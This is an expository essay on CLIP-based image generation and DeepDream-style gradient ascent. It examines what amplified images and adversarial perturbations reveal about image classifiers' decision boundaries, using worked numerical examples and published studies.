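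They represent the picture as a sum of components at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole image up to 224 × 224 pixels:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all components, each enlarged to 224 × 224)

The tanh function keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The program updates all the components together for 100 steps. At each step, it averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the picture and over three CLIP models, although one model is enough.

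A picture of four pixels shows why this favours large shapes. Suppose each pixel is the sum of its own value and one value shared by all four, ignoring the tanh. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, a step that raises each separate value by 1 raises the shared value by 4, because it receives all four gradients, so every pixel brightens by 5. If the gradient alternates +1, −1, +1, −1, the contributions to the shared value cancel and each pixel changes by only 1. The broad pattern therefore grows five times as fast as the fine one, though the network and its pixel gradients are unchanged.

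The method makes the search more likely to find another kind of image before it finds a noise-like one. Noise-like images are still possible, because the 224 × 224 component alone can represent any picture. In the paper's comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the shifted copies and several models gave some structure, and adding the resolutions gave a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker admit that they have no complete theory of why this works so well.

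They infer that CLIP contains much more knowledge of how things look than its usual use shows, and that both recognisable and noise-like pictures match what it has learned. The first inference is persuasive, because a preference for broad patterns could produce smooth blobs on its own but contains no information about volcanoes or the Brazilian flag, so that information must come from CLIP. The method can also recover a photograph's main contents, layout and much of its style from CLIP's 512-number summary, even though the photograph itself has 150,528 pixel values.

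Fort and Whitaker's statistical evidence is weaker. Detail in the pictures gets weaker at finer scales, much as it does in natural images, which they take as a sign that the method guides the search towards realistic pictures. But summing images at several resolutions favours coarse patterns for any network, so some of this similarity may have nothing to do with CLIP. Running the method on a CLIP model with random weights would show how much of the similarity remains without training.

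Picture quality is also an unreliable measure of what a model has learned. Results varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models produced particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason. A picture may therefore be bad because the search failed, even if the model has learned the feature.

The researchers also steered the results with extra prompts. CLIP tended to give higher scores to pictures with the description spelled out in them, so the team subtracted a weighted match to "Optical Character Recognition" to keep writing out. They added a match to terms such as "volumetric lighting" to improve the look. Both choices are sensible for making attractive pictures, but keeping writing out also removed evidence about how CLIP works. The unwanted writing suggests that the written word "volcano" can raise the score much as a volcano does.

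## What amplified images show about decision boundaries

A DeepDream picture in which a cloud has become a bird invites an argument about the network that produced it:

1. Gradient ascent turned a picture of a cloud into a picture of a bird.
2. So the network already half saw a bird in the cloud.
3. So the cloud lay near the boundary of the network's "bird" region.

The first statement is an observation. The second is close to the explanation that Mordvintsev and colleagues give, since their feedback loop starts from a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. That explanation may be right for the cloud, but when detectors overlap, gradient ascent can also produce an animal that the network did not respond to at first. The third statement is about distance, which a DeepDream run does not measure.

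### Amplifying a layer that has no "bird" score

The boundary between "bird" and "sky" depends on the logits for those two classes, but DeepDream usually maximizes the activations of a hidden layer instead. It can therefore fill a picture with bird-like parts without making "bird" the top class.

Suppose a hidden unit detects wings, and its activation a raises the bird and airplane logits equally. The logits are 1 + 2a for bird, 1.5 + 2a for airplane and 5 for sky. For the cloud image, a = 0.5, so the logits are 2, 2.5 and 5, and the network classifies it as sky. Amplification raises a to 5, which gives logits of 11, 11.5 and 5. The label changes to "airplane" when a passes 1.75, and further ascent will never change it to "bird", because the airplane logit is always 0.5 higher. Someone who sees feathered wings in the result would still say that the ascent had produced a bird.

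We can define decision boundaries for a hidden layer too. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) treats the layers after the hidden layer as a classifier of its activations and counts the regions in activation space. A researcher could use the same approach to check whether the amplified activations had crossed into the "bird" region. But distances between activations don't correspond directly to distances between pictures, since a tiny change to the pixels can move the activations a long way.

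### Climbing past the boundary

If the researcher amplifies the "bird" logit instead, the ascent may well cross the decision boundary, but it doesn't stop there. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* stops the ascent at a maximum number of updates, regardless of the label.

Suppose gradient ascent on two cloud images raises the "bird" logit relative to "sky" by 0.5 per step. "Bird" starts 2 logits behind in the first image and 20 behind in the second, so the label changes after 4 steps in the first and 40 in the second. After 100 steps, "bird" leads by 48 logits in the first and 30 in the second, and both softmax probabilities round to 100%. Both images now show a vivid bird, although the second started ten times as far from the decision boundary, measured in logits.

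A failed ascent is not good evidence that the decision boundary is far away either. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, trained some networks well past the point of lowest test loss. Many inputs away from the boundary then had loss gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Gradients this small can also stall an ascent on a softmax probability, regardless of how far away the boundary is.

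Some newer methods match typical activations instead of maximizing them. *VITAL* (2025) adjusts an image until its activations are distributed like those of real reference images, such as training pictures of one class. This discourages unnatural repetition and may give a better idea of a typical bird. But because the image is designed to be typical, it doesn't show where the class ends.

When an ascent changes the label of a cloud image to "bird", the straight-line distance from the original image to the first one labelled "bird" is an upper limit on the original's distance from the "bird" region. The limit may be very loose, because the ascent was not designed to find the nearest "bird" image.

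### Rare images that are easy to reach

When gradient ascent produces an image with a high "bird" score, this proves that such images exist, but not that they are common, because gradient ascent is good at finding rare images.

For example, take static with 3,072 values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let bird's lead over the other classes be w · x − 6, where the weights w have length 1. Across samples of static, w · x also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so only about one sample in a billion is labelled "bird". Yet a typical sample is only about 6 units from the boundary, far less than its distance of about 55 units from plain grey, and moving any sample far enough along w gets it labelled "bird".

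The search method also affects how many classes can be matched with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues got high confidence from AlexNet for far more classes when they searched regular patterns than when they searched static. The network was the same in both cases, so the number of successes does not measure the size of the high-confidence regions.

Burfitt and colleagues estimated the size of the decision boundary by picking random points, trying a very short one-step attack from each and counting how often the label changed. For a short enough attack, the share of points that change label is roughly proportional to the size of the boundary in the sampled part of the space. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries classified test images more accurately. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks,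 which have no built-in treatment of neighbouring pixels. Vanishing gradients make the attack less effective far from the training data, so the method can miss parts of the boundary there.

Plots of the labels models assign far from photographs also suggest that most labels are rare there. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) shuffled the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and plotted the labels on planes through three shuffled images. The plots showed large, smooth regions with few boundaries.

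They support this with a lemma: a network's output is nearly constant over most images of random pixels if it changes slowly enough between images. The condition is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) · ‖x − y‖

where f is an output between 0 and 1, n is the number of pixel values and L is a constant. The lemma gives a strong guarantee when L is small compared with √n. But an attack of length 0.5 can change an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's label on nearly every test photograph. If one such attack lowers a probability from 99% to 50%, L must be at least 54, and √n is only 55. The lemma then gives a negative lower limit for the probability that the output stays within 0.1 of its median, which is no guarantee at all. The plots are better evidence than the lemma for networks of this kind.

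### The nearest direction and the visible one

Most recognisable amplified images depend on an image prior. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) explains that without one, extreme pixels and structured fine patterns can produce high activations, so the usual remedy is a penalty that smooths the image. This penalty also rules out some of the changes that would take an image to the decision boundary.

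Let an image have two adjustable quantities, x1 for a smooth, visible shape and x2 for a faint, fine pattern. The score is x1 + 10·x2, the boundary is where it equals 0, and at the current image it equals −5. For a linear score f with weights w, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Here w is (1, 10), so ‖w‖² is 101. The shortest change adds 0.05 to x1 and 0.50 to x2, with length 5/√101, or 0.50. If only x1 may change, it has to rise by 5. The image's distance from the boundary is still 0.50, but a search restricted to smooth changes makes it look ten times as large.

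A prior usually penalizes fine patterns without ruling them out. If the penalty on a squared change in x2 is 100 times that on one in x1, the change that reaches the boundary with the smallest penalty adds 2.5 to x1 and 0.25 to x2. This change is still five times as long as the shortest one that does, and it consists mostly of the visible shape.

The formula comes from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which uses it to look for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's label. Because a network isn't linear, the program approximates it with a linear classifier around the current image. It calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class, steps to the nearest one and repeats this until the label changes. The average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm for GoogLeNet and 0.27% for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. It was 2% to 3% for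 two CIFAR-10 networks and 11% to 20% for two MNIST networks.

On the two ImageNet networks, the fast gradient sign method needed changes 13 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's. Part of this gap comes from using a single attack size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Still, a search that wasn't designed to minimise the distance to a decision boundary can overestimate it. DeepFool's figures are also upper limits, because choosing the best step at each point doesn't guarantee the smallest total change.

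*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that a linear approximation often gives a good estimate of the distance to the decision boundary but a misleading estimate of the direction to its nearest point. This makes a picture of the change harder to interpret, because the picture shows the direction.

### Whether the closest boundary lies in the fine detail

The two-direction example assumes that the score is most sensitive to fine patterns. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020). They wrote each image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to fine, and used DeepFool to find the smallest label-changing perturbation using only the waves in one narrow band at a time.

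On MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was much closer in the broad bands than in the fine ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across bands. So a prior that allows only broad changes doesn't always exclude the most sensitive directions, and on ImageNet it may keep many of them.

Fine patterns can still dominate when many of them change together. Suppose a score 10 below the boundary rises by 5 per unit of change in one broad direction and by 1 in each of 100 fine directions. The boundary is 2 units away in the broad direction and 10 units away in any single fine direction, but 1 unit away if all the fine ones change at once. This could explain why an unrestricted search produces fine noise even on a network that is more sensitive to each broad band than to each fine one. Broad changes can also be too faint to see, and a penalty that favours vivid, natural-looking shapes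 excludes these as well as fine noise.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence that natural-looking changes avoid the sensitive directions. It identifies 200 directions in which the boundary curves strongly around many different CIFAR-10 images. About 60% to 64% of the length of a typical adversarial perturbation lay within these directions, compared with 25% for random noise and only 9% to 10% for the difference between two photographs. A prior that makes changes look like differences between photographs would therefore steer the ascent mostly away from the directions in which these networks are vulnerable.

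Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested whether the distances reflect the data by swapping the broad and fine components of every training image and training new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the fine bands, although the new pattern wasn't an exact mirror image of the old one. The networks had the same design, so the design alone can't explain where the boundary was close.

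In another test, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with the finer three-quarters of their components removed. Its label changed only after very large changes in the fine bands, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower than usual. An ordinary network classified just 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, because it had learned to depend on fine detail that it could have done without.

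These measurements depend on choosing suitable directions. In an artificial data set with 100 dimensions, only one direction carried information about the label. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in the space spanned by three random directions at right angles to it. When the three directions were chosen completely at random, the median distance was 28, because each direction overlapped slightly with the informative one. Someone who measured only along random directions could miss both how close the boundary is and which feature is responsible.

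### Close in many directions at once

The argument about the cloud assumes that closeness to a boundary is special and needs explaining. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest label-changing perturbation, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of these directions.

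The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. The perturbations were still hard to notice at the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but became noticeable at about the twentieth for an adversarially trained one. The boundary was also usually close in directions between the measured ones, so the nearby points are not the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. The figures leave out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, which for the ordinary network could be up to 60% of the random mixtures.

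Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature, which was higher within the directions their attacks found than within random ones. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. This fits the finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most in the fine bands, even though the training perturbations were concentrated in the broad ones.

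So even if the cloud was close to a boundary, that would hardly distinguish it from other photographs. Most of these measurements give the distance to the nearest rival class, whichever it is, and "bird" might be farther away. But attackers can also reach a chosen class with small changes, as Szegedy and colleagues did with "ostrich". The short distance to "ostrich" didn't mean that the network had partly detected an ostrich in each photograph.

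### What the regions look like as a whole

Decision boundaries can be close to every photograph without splitting a class into separate regions. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether images with the same label belong to one connected region by looking for a path between them along which the label stays the same. Their program first checks the straight line between two images. If the label changes along it, the program moves the midpoint back into the region and repeats the process on the two segments joining that point to the images.

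One study tested CaffeNet on three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. Every pair included a validation photograph. The second image was another photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else perturbed to get that label, or a random image perturbed in the same way. For every pair, a program found a path between the two images along which the label stayed the same. A photograph of a puma and a speckled image perturbed to get the label "puma" therefore appear to belong to the same region.

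An amplified image can fall in the same region as real birds without resembling them. A continuous path of images from a photograph of a bird to an amplified cloud, all labeled "bird", would show only that the label can stay the same as the images change.

The regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* similarly reports that 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed inside the "ship" region. Paths made of several straight lines connected all the remaining pairs without leaving the region.

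Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, asked whether decision regions have holes. A ring-shaped region is connected, but a loop around its hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the region. They joined four images with the same label into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface on which every tested image kept that label. Whenever a test failed, the program divided that part of the surface into smaller pieces and moved any points outside the region back into it.

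The program filled all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers, two of them vision transformers. For 61 of these loops, the researchers had to choose other images from the class or rerun the program. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. The researchers had adjusted the random networks so that they used a range of labels. The program also failed on an artificial region with a known hole, as it should.

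The test can miss holes smaller than its resolution of half a brightness step per pixel, and the images on the surface can fall outside the valid pixel range. Swaminathan and Akgün distinguish the overall shape of a region from the distance between an image and the region's boundary. Their result allows for a "sky" region that has no holes but whose boundary is very close to every photograph of a cloud.

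### Maps through three images

Somepalli and colleagues drew more readable maps by plotting the labels on a plane through three ordinary training images. This plane contains every mixture of the three images, so it stays closer to photographs than a plane in a random direction does.

The maps were used to compare networks by counting how often two of them gave the same label to 2,500 points on each of 500 planes. Two ResNet-18 networks trained with a standard method from different random starting values agreed on 83.7% of the points. For two small vision transformers, the figure was 75.1%. The convolutional designs resembled one another more than they resembled the transformer.

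Network size also affected the maps. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, a ResNet-18 with barely enough capacity to fit them all had regions broken into many small pieces, and a second training run produced different pieces. Much narrower and much wider versions had smoother maps. An ascent on the fragmented network might therefore enter a small "bird" region that would not exist after retraining.

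A plane covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so a map of it doesn't show a boundary that lies just outside the plane. An image in the middle of a large, smooth region on the map may still be a fraction of a unit from another class. An amplified image doesn't replace either the map, which shows the classes within one plane, or the shortest perturbation, which gives the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction.

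### Turning an ascent into a measurement

Without further tests, an ascent shows that certain high-scoring images exist and that the combined changes along its path raise the score. This is narrower than the argument about the cloud, but still useful. Checking which parts of the picture contribute takes another step, such as erasing them one at a time. An ascent can also point to associations the network has learned, such as the one between dumbbells and arms.

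To support a claim about the boundary, a researcher would need to run the classifier after every step, save the last image before the label changes and the first one after it, and search between the two for the crossing point. A targeted version of DeepFool, which considers only the boundary with "bird", would then estimate the shortest distance for comparison. Repeating the ascent without the prior would show how much of the extra length the prior caused.

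The researcher also needs many starting images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues continued training a network after slightly altering 100 of its training images. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images but much less from 1,000 others, so distances measured around one image may not hold for another. Judging whether a distance is short also requires a comparison.

The table gives invented results for three starting images, with the distance each travels before its label becomes "bird".

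| Starting image | Shortest change found | Change at the crossing point, with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud that people say looks like a bird | 0.6 | 4 |
| Cloud that people say does not | 0.6 | 12 |
| Fire engine | 0.7 | 13 |

All three images would turn into birds in a long ascent, and all three are close to the "bird" boundary, so closeness can't be a sign that the network partly detected a bird. But the bird-like cloud needs only a third as much visible change as the other cloud. If this difference held across many clouds and several priors, it would be evidence that the network responds to something like the resemblance people see. If the last column were about 12 for every image, the amplified birds would show nothing about the clouds.

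Horovicz and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their cloud experiment. They found that the size of the change a detector needed before it recognised an animal was only weakly related to what people saw in the cloud.
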